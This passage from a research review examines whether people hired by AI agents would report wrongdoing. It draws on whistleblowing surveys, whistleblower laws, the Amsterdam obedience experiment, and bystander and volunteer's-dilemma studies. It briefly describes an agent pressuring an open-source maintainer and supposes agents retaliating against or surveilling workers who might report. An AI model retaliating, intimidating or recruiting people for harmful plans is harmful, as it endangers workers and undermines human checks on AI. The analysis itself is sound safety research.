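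This matters for plans that involve many people. Five witnesses may be likely to produce at least one report, but most reports go to a boss. If each witness independently has a 6% chance of reporting outside the organization, the chance that at least one does is only about 27%. People with no trustworthy boss to tell might report outside more often, but neither study can show how much more often.

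Money seems to make a large difference. Under the False Claims Act, people who reveal fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, much of which the government pays for, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and the number of layers of management in each company. Three of the whistleblowers in their sample received an average of $46.7 million. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002, after the Enron scandal, had any effect. The sample included only 27 employee whistleblowers and the law was new, so a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

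Of those 27 people, 82% of the ones whose names became known said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. The 2009 manuscript gives the share who hid their identity as 45% in one place and 37% in another. The lower figure fits the other percentages better, and implies that 17 people were named and 14 of them reported one of these outcomes.

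Avoiding legal liability seems to have been a reason to speak for about a third of the named employees. That is encouraging, because someone recruited by an AI agent who discovers a crime halfway through a job may also want to go to the police before being caught. Some of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit, so having taken part does not always keep people quiet.

### Whether fear of retaliation stops people

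The best-known evidence on whether fear of retaliation deters reporting is *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), which pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people in total. The threat of retaliation was associated with weaker intentions to report but was unrelated to actual reporting, which is confusing because retaliation seems an obvious deterrent. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were also more strongly related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had.

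Bjørkelo and Bye argue in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design* that it is premature to conclude that people worry about retaliation when they imagine reporting but ignore it when something serious happens. The studies of actual reporting measured fear after people had decided whether to report. In one of them, Miceli and Near asked federal employees how confident they were that nobody would retaliate if they reported something, and then whether they had reported anything in the past year. Employees who had gone outside the agency expected retaliation most, but some may have expected it because they had already suffered it. If fear stops some people from reporting, and reporting makes others afraid, the two effects can cancel out and leave no correlation between fear and reporting.

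Later studies disagree. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) reanalysed the federal survey of 2010 and found much the same pattern as the meta-analysis: fear of reprisal predicted what witnesses said they would do, but not what they had done. However, witnesses who attached more importance to anonymity and protection were less likely to have reported, which seems to reflect fear as well. Concern for people outside the organisation was the strongest predictor of reporting, with each extra point on a five-point scale multiplying the odds by 1.32.

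Their counts also give a more reliable reporting rate for 2010. Of the 3,677 witnesses who answered, 1,764 (48%) told someone in a position to act, which is close to the 1992 rate.

Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, found that fear reduces actual reporting. He surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. Those who had suspected a serious economic crime at work said whether they had reported it and what they had feared beforehand. The others answered similar questions about an imagined case. Among people who had faced a real decision, reporting was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of fear on a five-point scale.

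Oelrich's conclusion that people underestimate how much fear will affect them is less convincing. He coded real decisions as 1 or 5, but people who imagined a case could choose any value from 1 to 5, and the more extreme coding probably inflated the effect of fear on real decisions. When he compared the real decisions with only the most extreme answers to the imagined case, the difference was no longer significant. His respondents also had to remember how afraid they had been, so the problem of timing remains. Fear probably does stop some people from reporting, but none of these studies gives a reliable estimate of how many.

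### Whom the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly forbid employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing. Their coverage varies a good deal, especially for platform workers, who find jobs through a website or app and are often legally self-employed.

| Law | Employees | Contractors | Platform workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as employees or as self-employed people |
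| California's SB 53 (2025) | Only some safety staff at developers of the most powerful AI models | No | No |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection bill (not passed) | Yes | Yes | Probably, as independent contractors |

The EU directive would cover many people who report an AI agent that hired them. They need only reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. The directive prohibits retaliation such as cancelling a contract for services or harming someone's reputation online, which would presumably include posting a malicious review.

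But the directive applies only to breaches of EU law in certain areas, such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It does not cover theft or assault, although member states can go further, and Germany's law covers criminal offences generally. The breach must also concern an organisation that the person works for or deals with through work. A company that runs an agent meets this condition, but somebody who runs one from a laptop at home may not.

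SB 53 would give people who work for an AI agent almost no help. It sets safety rules for companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and it protects those of their employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A protected report must concern a violation of SB 53 or a danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would not protect a courier hired by an agent, even if the agent ran on one of these companies' models and the courier had uncovered a plot to kill hundreds of people.

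The closest fit is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which senators from both parties introduced that May. It went to the committee that deals with labour. It had not passed by October 2026, when the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, was still campaigning for it.

The bill responds to a gap that AI researchers had complained about. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but the dangers that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, and other AI staff feared were not illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

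The U.S. Senate bill would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, or a violation of federal law committed during the use of AI. Fraud by an AI agent would seem to qualify. The bill also defines an employer as any person who pays someone for work, so someone hired for a single errand could be covered. An AI agent is not a legal person, but the individual or company that runs it is, and a worker could argue that the individual or company is the one paying.

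Enforcing these rights would be harder. The worker would have to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, and officials would have to notify the employer, which is difficult if nobody knows who runs the account. A worker who won could receive double back pay, which would be $80 for a lost $40 job, plus damages and legal fees. The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people with authority at the employer. It does not mention the press, and a complaint to a hiring site would count only if the site were the employer or a regulator, which it usually isn't.

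Another bill, at an earlier stage, would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at workplaces under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced it in October 2026.

People recruited by an AI agent in the United States already have some protection under a more general law. It is a federal crime to knowingly retaliate against anyone, including by interfering with their livelihood, for giving the police truthful information about a federal offence. The law also protects informants who aren't employees. But prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended the retaliation, which would be hard if an agent cancelled the worker's next three jobs without telling its user.

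None of these laws gives workers immunity for their own part in a crime. For someone who has already bought the fertiliser or rented the storage space, immunity may matter more than protection from an employer they never expected to work for again.

### Would people fear an AI employer less?

It is reasonable to argue that people who work for an AI agent would report its wrongdoing. The most common deterrents that Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had to overcome were losing social status (at least 47% of cases), retaliation (at least 43%) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (at least 40%). An AI agent has no social circle to exclude a worker from, probably holds no grudge, and cannot ruin a career that the worker is pursuing elsewhere. Dismissal, which 20–30% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered, means little to someone whose job ends that day anyway.

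But a grudge is only one reason to retaliate. Human managers also punish people to discredit a report or to warn others, and an agent pursuing a goal could have the same reasons. The agent that pressured an open-source maintainer in the AI Security Institute's exercise did not need a grudge. An agent would gain most from threatening a worker before they report. Once the police know about the plan, punishing the worker achieves little unless other workers hear of it.

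An agent could also retaliate by withholding payment, leaving a bad review or complaining to the hiring site. For someone who relies on the site for most of their income, a damaged rating could be worse than losing one job. An agent that manages regular staff can threaten their jobs too, as when the AI agent running a San Francisco shop recommended a dismissal.

Surveillance makes this worse. An agent may ask for photographs, live location or frequent updates as proof of work, and it can review all of them. It may then know the worker's name, face and address, while the worker knows only an account name. In an ordinary workplace, by contrast, employees usually know who their boss is and can sometimes report anonymously.

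There may also be people behind the agent. A company might sue, and a criminal might do something worse. Four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Workers often cannot tell whether a human or software is hiring them, so one who suspects a serious crime has good reason to imagine a dangerous person behind the account. The decision to report depends on whom the worker believes they are dealing with, so they might fear an agent with nobody behind it as much as they would fear a gang.

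Even if workers did fear an AI employer less, they might not report more. Oelrich's respondents averaged 3.3 on a five-point scale of fear, and as a rough estimate from his results, lowering that to 1 would raise reporting by about 18 percentage points. But he also counted measures that encourage people to act on wrongdoing, such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct and training. Each measure was associated with about 15 percentage points more reporting, and the average respondent had 1.6 of them. A person hired by an AI agent for an errand would probably have none, which would lower reporting by about 24 points and more than cancel the gain.

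This calculation applies correlations among ordinary employees to a situation very different from the ones they came from, and the difference of 6 points is too small to mean much. It may also be too favorable to the AI employer, because one of Oelrich's three questions about fear was whether people worried that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly. Someone who reports an anonymous account to the police has more reason than most to worry about that.

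## The Amsterdam experiment: what people predict and what they do

Employees who answer surveys have seen different kinds of wrongdoing, and researchers usually can't check what they say they did about it. Psychologists can avoid both problems by staging the same wrongdoing for everyone and watching what people do. *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) describes an experiment of this kind, which the two ran with Paul Van Lange at a university in Amsterdam and published in 2012. Most of the students in the experiment complied with an unethical request, although almost nobody in a separate group of students expected to do so.

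### The request and the postbox

Each student met an experimenter who was studying how sensory deprivation affects the brain. He said that a pilot study had caused panic, hallucinations and other traumatic reactions. He then asked the student to persuade other students to take part in the research by writing a message that called it "exciting" and "incredible" and left out the harm.

A student could comply by writing the message or refuse to write it. The laboratory also had a postbox on the wall, and according to Fischer and Gollwitzer, students knew they could use it to report unethical conduct to the local ethics committee. A form set out the university's standards, such as protecting participants from psychological harm. Anyone who thought the sensory deprivation research violated those standards only had to tick a box on the form and post it.

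The researchers excluded 11 of the original 160 participants because they were suspicious of the experiment, leaving 149. A separate group of 138 students predicted what they themselves would do in the same situation.

| Response | Predicted for themselves (138 students) | Actually did it (149 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 4% | 77% |
| Refused without reporting | 32% | 14% |
| Reported | 64% | 9% |

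Only 14 people reported, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 15% because of chance alone. Excluding the 11 suspicious students made little difference, since the rate would have been 16% (25 out of 160) even if all of them had reported. A bigger concern is that other students may have been suspicious but didn't say so. They might have written the message because they assumed nobody would be harmed.

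The researchers also compared the personalities and backgrounds of the three groups and found no significant differences. This suggests that the students who complied were not unusually callous or timid. Psychiatrists also underestimated obedience in Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. The psychiatrists expected about 1% to obey to the end, but about 65% did.

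### What the gap means for surveys about AI

This gap is much larger than the one between federal employees' intentions and their actual reporting in 1992. Both groups in Amsterdam faced the same wrongdoing, so differences in what people saw cannot explain the gap. The students making predictions could take their time to think about the request, with no experimenter waiting for them to start typing. A written description also makes it obvious that the question is about ethics, which may be less obvious to someone who came to do a writing task.

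So if 64% of freelancers told a survey that they would report an AI agent for an unethical request, the share who actually would could easily be 9%. The gap probably depends on the situation, though, so dividing every survey result by seven would be a mistake.

The predictions are even more misleading about how well people would work as a check. If an AI agent again approached people one at a time until somebody accepted or reported, the chance that a report came first would be:

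- If people behaved as the students predicted: 64 / (64 + 4) ≈ 94%
- If they behaved as the students did: 9 / (9 + 77) ≈ 10%

The second figure suggests that human judgment is a weak safeguard against a plan that needs only one helper. If the agent needed ten, the chance of at least one report before it had recruited them all would be about 67% (1 − (77/86)¹⁰). This assumes that people decide independently and that each sees the wrongdoing as plainly as the students did. The second assumption is unlikely to hold for someone hired to rent a storage unit.

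### Games in which reporting costs money

Economists study reporting with games in which participants can lose earnings by doing the right thing. Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, divided 222 German students into 111 pairs, each with a manager and an employee. The pairs earned money by counting how often the digit 7 appeared in tables of numbers. In each of the last 11 of the 16 rounds, the manager also received 10 Taler (€1.25) to pass on to a real charity for children in South Africa who had lost their parents to HIV. The manager could instead split the money with the employee, who would get 4 Taler.

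An employee who saw this could accept the share or report the manager to headquarters. Reporting always got the charity the money for that round and every later one, but it also broke up the pair and cut both players' pay. An employee who reported at the first opportunity gave up about 5 Taler a round, or nearly €7 in total. The average participant took home about €15.50.

Of the 111 managers, 88 kept the charity's money at least once, and 33 of their 88 employees (37.5%) reported them. Only ten did so immediately. The other 23 first accepted a share of the money, sometimes for many rounds. Among the 34 employees whose managers took the money at the first opportunity, five reported at once and ten waited at least five rounds. By then a report cost less than €4, so some of them may have been waiting for the cost to fall.

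In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) used a game with 471 students in California to test what would make people more willing to report. Each firm had a manager and two employees, and the manager could "break the law" to double a fund that all three shared, at a cost of $1 to each of six members of the public. Reporting cost an employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and it did not compensate the public.

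In some sessions, employees who reported also received a $5 reward, which left them $2.50 better off. In some, members of the public could send them a smiling, neutral or frowning face. Butler and colleagues also varied whether the public knew that the manager's lawbreaking had cost them money. These are the shares of employees who were willing to report:

| Public can send faces? | Reward? | Public unaware of its losses | Public aware of its losses |
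|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 23% |
| No | Yes | 59% | 21% |
| Yes | No | 9% | 18% |
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 57% |

Overall, 33% of employees were willing to report, but that average mixes people who would lose money with people who would gain it. Without a reward, the rate was never above 23%. Rewards raised it a great deal in three of the four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth, where the public knew about its losses but could not send faces. Butler and colleagues suggest that payment may have displaced a moral motive there, but they did not design the experiment to test this. Each cell of the table contains only about 26 people, so the details could easily change in a larger study.

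The possibility of public judgment seemed to discourage reporting when the public did not know it was losing money, perhaps because employees expected to look like snitches. When the public did know, the possibility of judgment increased reporting only if there was also a reward. This is some reason to think that a site where AI agents hire people could get more reports by paying for them. A payment of $50 for a well-founded report would be more than many errands pay, although it would also attract false reports.

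Even the rates without a reward may be too high, because the employees risked very little. They had to decide in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Only one of the experiment's four paid stages counted, and within a firm only one employee's answer did. So an employee who was certain that the manager would break the law could expect to lose about 31 cents by promising to report:

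$2.50 × 1/4 × 1/2 ≈ $0.31

Only about 8% of managers broke the law, and a report took effect in three of 103 firms. This makes the game rather like a survey of intentions. Butler and colleagues defend the method by citing a review of earlier experiments, which found that treatment effects on decisions made in advance also appear when people decide on the spot. This finding supports the comparisons between conditions more than the percentages.

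### Why more people reported in the games

Bartuli and colleagues found a reporting rate about four times the rate in Amsterdam. Much of the difference seems to arise because most of the employees had several rounds in which to report, while the Amsterdam students had one short session. The first time their manager kept the money, only 11% of employees (10 of 88) reported it, almost the same rate as in Amsterdam.

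The games also make several steps towards reporting easier. The instructions explained that the money belonged to a charity, or that the manager was breaking the law, so employees hardly had to work out whether anything was wrong. Employees also had to choose between accepting and reporting before the game could continue, whereas a student in Amsterdam could write the message and go home without ever thinking about the postbox.

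The games and the Amsterdam experiment also differed in the kind of authority people faced. The managers in the games were anonymous students at other computers, who could not argue with an employee or look disappointed, while the experimenter in Amsterdam made the request in person. In a later study with 600 students in Palermo, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo used almost the same script and tested what would help people defy the experimenter. Students were more likely to refuse when two other people in the room, secretly working with the researchers, objected to the request. They were also more likely to refuse when the experimenter made a second, self-interested demand, or when they had already stood up to somebody else.

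Bocchiaro and Zimbardo also told some students that the previous participant had refused. They do not list this among the things that increased disobedience, so the physical presence of people who refuse may matter. If so, people whom an AI agent hires separately might be less likely to refuse, since they rarely meet.

People recruited by an AI agent resemble the players in that the agent cannot stand over them while they work, although they might still defer to its instructions. But they are also like the Amsterdam students, because the agent has no reason to present reporting it as one of two options. Unless the hiring site does so, they have to think of it themselves.

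### People who are already involved

Someone who has already done part of a harmful job for an AI agent has a reason to keep quiet. But in Bartuli and colleagues' game, 23 of the 33 employees who reported had first accepted some of the money meant for orphans, which made them accomplices in a mild sense. Going along with wrongdoing therefore does not seem to commit people to silence. However, these employees faced no punishment for the money they had taken, while someone who has helped with a real crime might go to prison.

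In *An Experimental Study on Potential Whistleblowing Intentions in Conspiracy*, Taguchi, Sawada and Hirose used a written scenario to test the effect of complicity directly. An accountant called Pat finds an invoice showing that his company is making uniforms from cheap Central American fabric, although its contract requires North American fabric. The wrongdoer is either Pat's boss or a colleague, and in half of the versions Pat realises that he has become involved in the fraud. Participants rated how likely Pat was to call an anonymous hotline, from 0 to 100.

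The average was 62 when Pat was involved and 59 when he was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average was also almost the same whether the wrongdoer was his boss (61) or a colleague (60). The 184 participants were Americans who did small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so they were more like the people an AI agent might hire than most students are.

Taguchi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that involvement with a boss creates a conflict between fairness and the risk of reporting. Among the 50 people who read the version with a boss, those who thought Pat would consider the risk to his career rated him less likely to report (p = 0.094). The relationship was weaker and not significant when the accomplice was a colleague. The difference between the two estimates is smaller than its margin of error, so this is very weak evidence that career risk matters more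 when the accomplice is a boss.

The scenario probably also understates how much complicity matters. It describes no penalty for Pat, and readers may have seen him as innocent because he got involved before he knew about the fraud. Asking participants about Pat instead of themselves should make their answers less flattering, but those answers are still predictions about a fictional accountant.

Immunity might help people who do have something to hide. Butler and colleagues cite several bribery experiments in which amnesty for whistleblowers strongly deterred illegal deals between people who dealt with each other only once, but had less effect in longer relationships. Most jobs for an AI agent would be one-time deals. But whistleblower laws seldom offer immunity, and an agent might not be deterred the way a person offering a bribe would be.

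### Reports that lead to little

Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, studied whether people report others when doing so is unlikely to have much effect. Groups of three students played ten rounds together. In each round, a player could earn €1 safely, or €1.50 by making a choice with a 0.3% chance of wiping out the whole group's earnings. The others could anonymously report anyone who took the risk, for 10 cents per report.

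In one version, a reported player had a 50% chance of losing the extra 50 cents. Players made only 5.5% of the reports they could have made, and 71 of 651 risky choices (11%) led to a report. In another version, a reported player always ended up with only 25 cents for the round. Players then made 27% of possible reports, and 19 of 44 risky choices (43%) led to one. Reporting cost the same in both versions, so people seem much more willing to pay for a report when the punishment is harsher and more certain. Both changed at once, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

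The weak system may also have made behaviour worse. Players took the risk 56% of the time when others could report them for mild punishment, compared with 42% when nobody could report them and they always kept the bonus. Krügel and Uhl argue that a small penalty can make people feel entitled to misbehave as long as they accept the penalty. This effect is less certain than the one on reporting, because the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). If the effect is real, a report button on a hiring site that leads only to a warning could make workers more willing to accept dubious jobs.

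The players may not have thought of the risky choice as misconduct, since the instructions only called it "alternative B". Some said they had not reported anyone because a report would not reduce the group's chance of losing everything. A person who expects an AI agent to open a new account the next day might not report it for the same reason.

### How much laboratory studies can tell us

Most of these participants were students, who may defer to a researcher at their own university more than a freelancer would defer to an account name, so the Amsterdam figure could be too low. On the other hand, refusing cost the students in Palermo no money, because they received their €4 before the experimenter made his request and could keep it if they withdrew. A freelancer who refuses a job usually doesn't get paid.

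The encounters were also short. In Palermo, students had two minutes alone to think about the request and then five minutes at the computer. An employee can spend months gathering evidence and working up the courage to report, and some of the students who complied might have contacted the ethics committee a week later. This limitation matters less for people who work for an AI agent, because many of their jobs would be over in an hour.

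Panic and hallucinations are not trivial harms, but the students may have assumed that the university would never let the study go ahead. People would probably be more willing to report a plan to kill someone, just as federal employees were more willing to report dangers to health and safety than theft. But more people reported wrongdoing in the economic games, where the harm was milder, so seriousness is not the only thing that matters.

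Fischer and Gollwitzer compare four ways of studying whistleblowing and conclude that none is best overall:

| Method | What it records | Resistance to flattering answers | Cost | Deceives participants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined scenario | What people say they would do | Weak | Low | No |
| Recalled experience | What people say they did | Mixed | Low | No |
| Staged wrongdoing | What people do | Fairly strong | High | Usually |
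| Economic game | What people choose when money is at stake | Strong | Medium | No |

In the examples Fischer and Gollwitzer compared, more than 60% of people in scenario studies said they would report, while fewer than 40% reported in staged studies and games. They chose only two studies for each method, and the studies differed in many other ways, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Games can show whether a reward or a harsher penalty changes behaviour, but their reporting rates depend heavily on payoffs the researchers chose. Recalled experiences involve real wrongdoing in real workplaces, which no laboratory can reproduce. Fischer and Gollwitzer recommend using all four methods on the same people to see whether the results agree.

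Staging wrongdoing would be the most informative way to study people recruited by an AI agent. Researchers could have an agent hire freelancers for a job that gradually starts to look harmful, then count how many stop and how many tell someone. They would have to deceive the freelancers, which the American Psychological Association's ethics code allows only when the study is valuable enough and no method without deception would work. They would also need to warn the police, in case a freelancer reported the job.

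## Bystander studies: whether more witnesses make an alarm more likely

Extra witnesses make a report more likely if each decides independently. But people are often less likely to act in an emergency when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. If each person's chance of reporting falls far enough, ten witnesses could be no more likely than one to produce a report.

Research on the bystander effect began after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched a man attack her for more than half an hour without phoning the police. Later researchers have questioned this account, but it led the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to look for an explanation other than the apathy of city people.

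### The seizure experiment

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment with 72 students. Each sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings, though the student didn't know it. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, begged for help, said he was going to die, and choked.

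The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so the student could not ask what anyone else was doing. The experimenter had said he would not be listening. To get help, the student had to leave the room, where an assistant was sitting at the end of the corridor. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the student believed were listening:

| Other witnesses, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Average response time |
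|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

When the session ended after six minutes, all the students who thought they were the only witness had reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought there were four others. Everyone who reported it did so within the first three minutes.

This study measured whether people told somebody who could deal with the problem, which makes it more relevant to whistleblowing than the many bystander studies that measure direct help, such as breaking up a fight.

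The students who stayed in their rooms cared what happened to the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still trying to decide whether to report and had never decided against it.

Their main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, since only a lone witness knows that any help must come from them. They also suggest that a group shares the blame if nobody acts, and that people who cannot see the other witnesses may assume one of them is already getting help. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and neither can the students' own accounts, because those in groups said the other people had made no difference to what they did. A survey that asked freelancers whether they would leave a report to somebody else could therefore miss the effect.

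### Whether anyone reports

The bystander effect concerns how often each person acts. The victim cares whether anyone does. If N witnesses decide independently, and each reports with probability p, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Darley and Latané used this formula to work out what would have happened in groups of real students. With the rates from their experiment, it gives:

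- One witness: 0.85
- Two witnesses: 1 − 0.38² ≈ 0.86
- Five witnesses: 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84

Each person's reluctance to report almost exactly cancelled the gain from having more witnesses. The match is probably this close by luck, since only 13 students believed that there were four other witnesses. With so few students, the true chance that each would report could be anywhere from about 13% to 58%, so the chance that at least one person in a group of five would report could be anywhere from about 49% to 99%.

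The result also depends on how long witnesses have to respond. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had gone for help, but none of those who thought there were four others had. After six minutes, at least one person in a group of five would almost certainly have reported the emergency (1 − 0.38⁵ ≈ 0.99). A delay of a minute or two, which matters a great deal to someone who is choking, matters very little to the victims of a three-year fraud.

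### The volunteer's dilemma

Witnesses may each leave reporting to the others, even if they all want someone to report. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analysed this problem as a game and linked it to diffusion of responsibility. Each of N people receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. A lone witness would always act, because b − c is greater than zero. In a group, each person would prefer somebody else to act.

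Suppose that the witnesses are all alike and cannot agree on who should act. The standard solution is for each of them to act with the same probability, set so that nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour. At that probability, acting and staying silent must be equally attractive. Acting gives b − c for certain. Staying silent gives b unless the other N − 1 people also stay silent. If each person stays silent with probability q, then:

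b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody acts is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If reporting costs a fifth as much as it is worth, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are:

| Witnesses | Chance that a given person reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | 20% |

In this model, adding witnesses always makes silence more likely, but the chance of silence never exceeds c/b. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) confirmed in a laboratory test that people volunteer less often in larger groups.

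The prediction that larger groups fail to help more often has less support. Campos-Mercade's *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* found that each person in a larger group was slower and less likely to help, but the person in need got help sooner and more often. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar result from an experiment with gifts of money, in which each person gave less often when others could also give, but the recipient ended up better off.

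### When a group does better than one person

In the basic model, everybody would report if they were alone, but most federal employees who saw wrongdoing in the 1980s did not report it. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) extends the model to include people who would never act because they would lose more than they gained.

This changes the result. If willing people are rare, they cannot count on anybody else, so all of them act. A larger group is then better simply because it is more likely to include one of them. If willing people are common, they start to leave the job to one another. A group does better than one person as long as the share of people who would act alone is below:

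1 − (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the personal downside of reporting is a fifth as large as the benefit that willing people see in it, ten witnesses are more likely than one to produce a report unless more than 83% of people would report alone. If the downside is four-fifths as large as the benefit, ten witnesses are more likely to produce a report only when fewer than 22% would report alone. So having more witnesses helps most when a few people care a great deal, and it can make a report less likely when many people care just enough to act if nobody else will.

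Campos-Mercade tested the idea on 378 people in Hamburg. Each had €10 and could pay €3 to help a stranger, who received €5 if at least one person in the group paid. Overall, people paid 56% of the time when they were alone, 43% in pairs and 36% in groups of three. If they decided independently, the chance that somebody paid would be about 56%, 68% and 74%, so the stranger was better off with more potential helpers.

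People who had paid when alone were less likely to pay when they expected others to. Campos-Mercade grouped some of them with people who had mostly paid too, and others with people who mostly had not. In groups of three, 40% of those with generous companions paid, compared with 60% of those with selfish ones. Workers might therefore report an agent less often if it could convince them that their colleagues were unusually conscientious.

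*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis of helping experiments across a wider range of situations, confirmed that other people's presence makes an individual less likely to help. Campos-Mercade used its data to examine whether anyone in a group helped. In 48 of the 80 studies that allowed the comparison, a group was more likely than one person to provide help, and in the other 32 it was less likely. A single person became more likely than a group to provide help once about 80% of people would help alone. The seizure experiment, at 85%, was close to that point, so a near tie there roughly fits the pattern.

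The 80% figure is only a rough guide. If the people tested alone in a small study happen to be unusually helpful, a single person will look better than a group for that reason alone, which strengthens the observed pattern. Under the model, the tipping point also changes with how risky or burdensome it is to act. Still, the federal reporting rates of 30% to 50% are well below 80%, which is a weak reason to expect several witnesses to do better than one. It is weak because many of those employees knew that others had seen the same thing, and more of them might have reported if they had been the only witness.

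### Street fights and less obvious wrongdoing

The most encouraging evidence comes from recordings of real conflicts. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 street-camera clips from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, showing public conflicts ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the clips, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three countries.

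The average clip showed about 16 bystanders, and nearly four of them intervened. About three-quarters of the bystanders did nothing, even though someone tried to help in nine out of ten conflicts. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.10. If the odds were 4 to 1 (an 80% chance), five more bystanders would raise them to about 6.4 to 1 (87%).

Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person was less likely to act in a crowd, and they counted even a calming gesture as intervening. Earlier studies found much lower rates of intervention. In one based on official case files, a bystander tried to mediate in only 11% of incidents, while observers in bars recorded calming interventions in 26% to 40% of assaults. Philpot and colleagues argue that files and observers miss much of what happens in a chaotic fight. That seems right, but some of the difference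 probably comes from different definitions of intervening.

The 90.9% is also a rate of helping, not of reporting. People in the clips mostly helped by stepping between the fighters, pulling somebody away or calming them down. The footage had no sound, so it could not show whether a bystander said they were calling the police.

Witnesses to a fight also have several advantages that a whistleblower who finds a suspicious invoice lacks. Everyone nearby can hear and see that something is wrong, and nobody has to gather evidence or find the right office. Bystanders can see whether anyone else has stepped in, and several can restrain an attacker more safely than one. Philpot and colleagues' clips came from city centres full of bars, where there were many witnesses.

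Danger seems to matter as well. In an experiment that The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported, Peter Fischer and others had participants watch a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of people who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant did. When he was large and frightening, the figures were 44% and 40%. If two real witnesses had acted independently at these rates, the chance of help would have been:

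- Small man: 1 − 0.94² ≈ 12%, against 50% for one witness
- Large man: 1 − 0.60² = 64%, against 44% for one witness

A second witness made help much less likely in the mild case and more likely in the dangerous one. The mild case is also a clear exception to the 80% rule, since one witness was far more likely to provide help than two would have been, even though only half of lone witnesses helped. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues suggest that people recognise dangerous emergencies as real more quickly and clearly, which makes them more upset and more likely to help.

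Most work for a misbehaving AI agent would probably resemble the mild case or show no sign of wrongdoing. A worker who discovered a plan to kill people would be more like the witnesses to the large man's violence. So the bystander effect might be weakest for the most dangerous plans, provided that somebody recognises them.

### Evidence from workplaces

Emergencies last minutes and usually involve strangers, so the same effect may not appear among employees. Choo, Grimm and colleagues tested for it in a laboratory game about reporting (*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, 2019). One player proposed how to divide a pot of money among several others, who could reject the offer. Some of these players were insiders who knew the size of the pot and could pay to reveal it to the outsiders.

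When the pot was small, insiders had a selfish reason to reveal it, because outsiders might otherwise reject a fair offer that looked stingy. When the pot was large, revealing it could only be a favour to the outsiders. About 60% of insiders blew the whistle in both cases if they were the only one who could. When a second insider could also do it, the rate fell to 20% for the large pot but did not fall for the small one. If the two insiders decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be:

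- Unselfish motive: 1 − 0.8² = 36%, down from 60% with one insider
- Selfish motive: 1 − 0.4² = 84%, up from 60%

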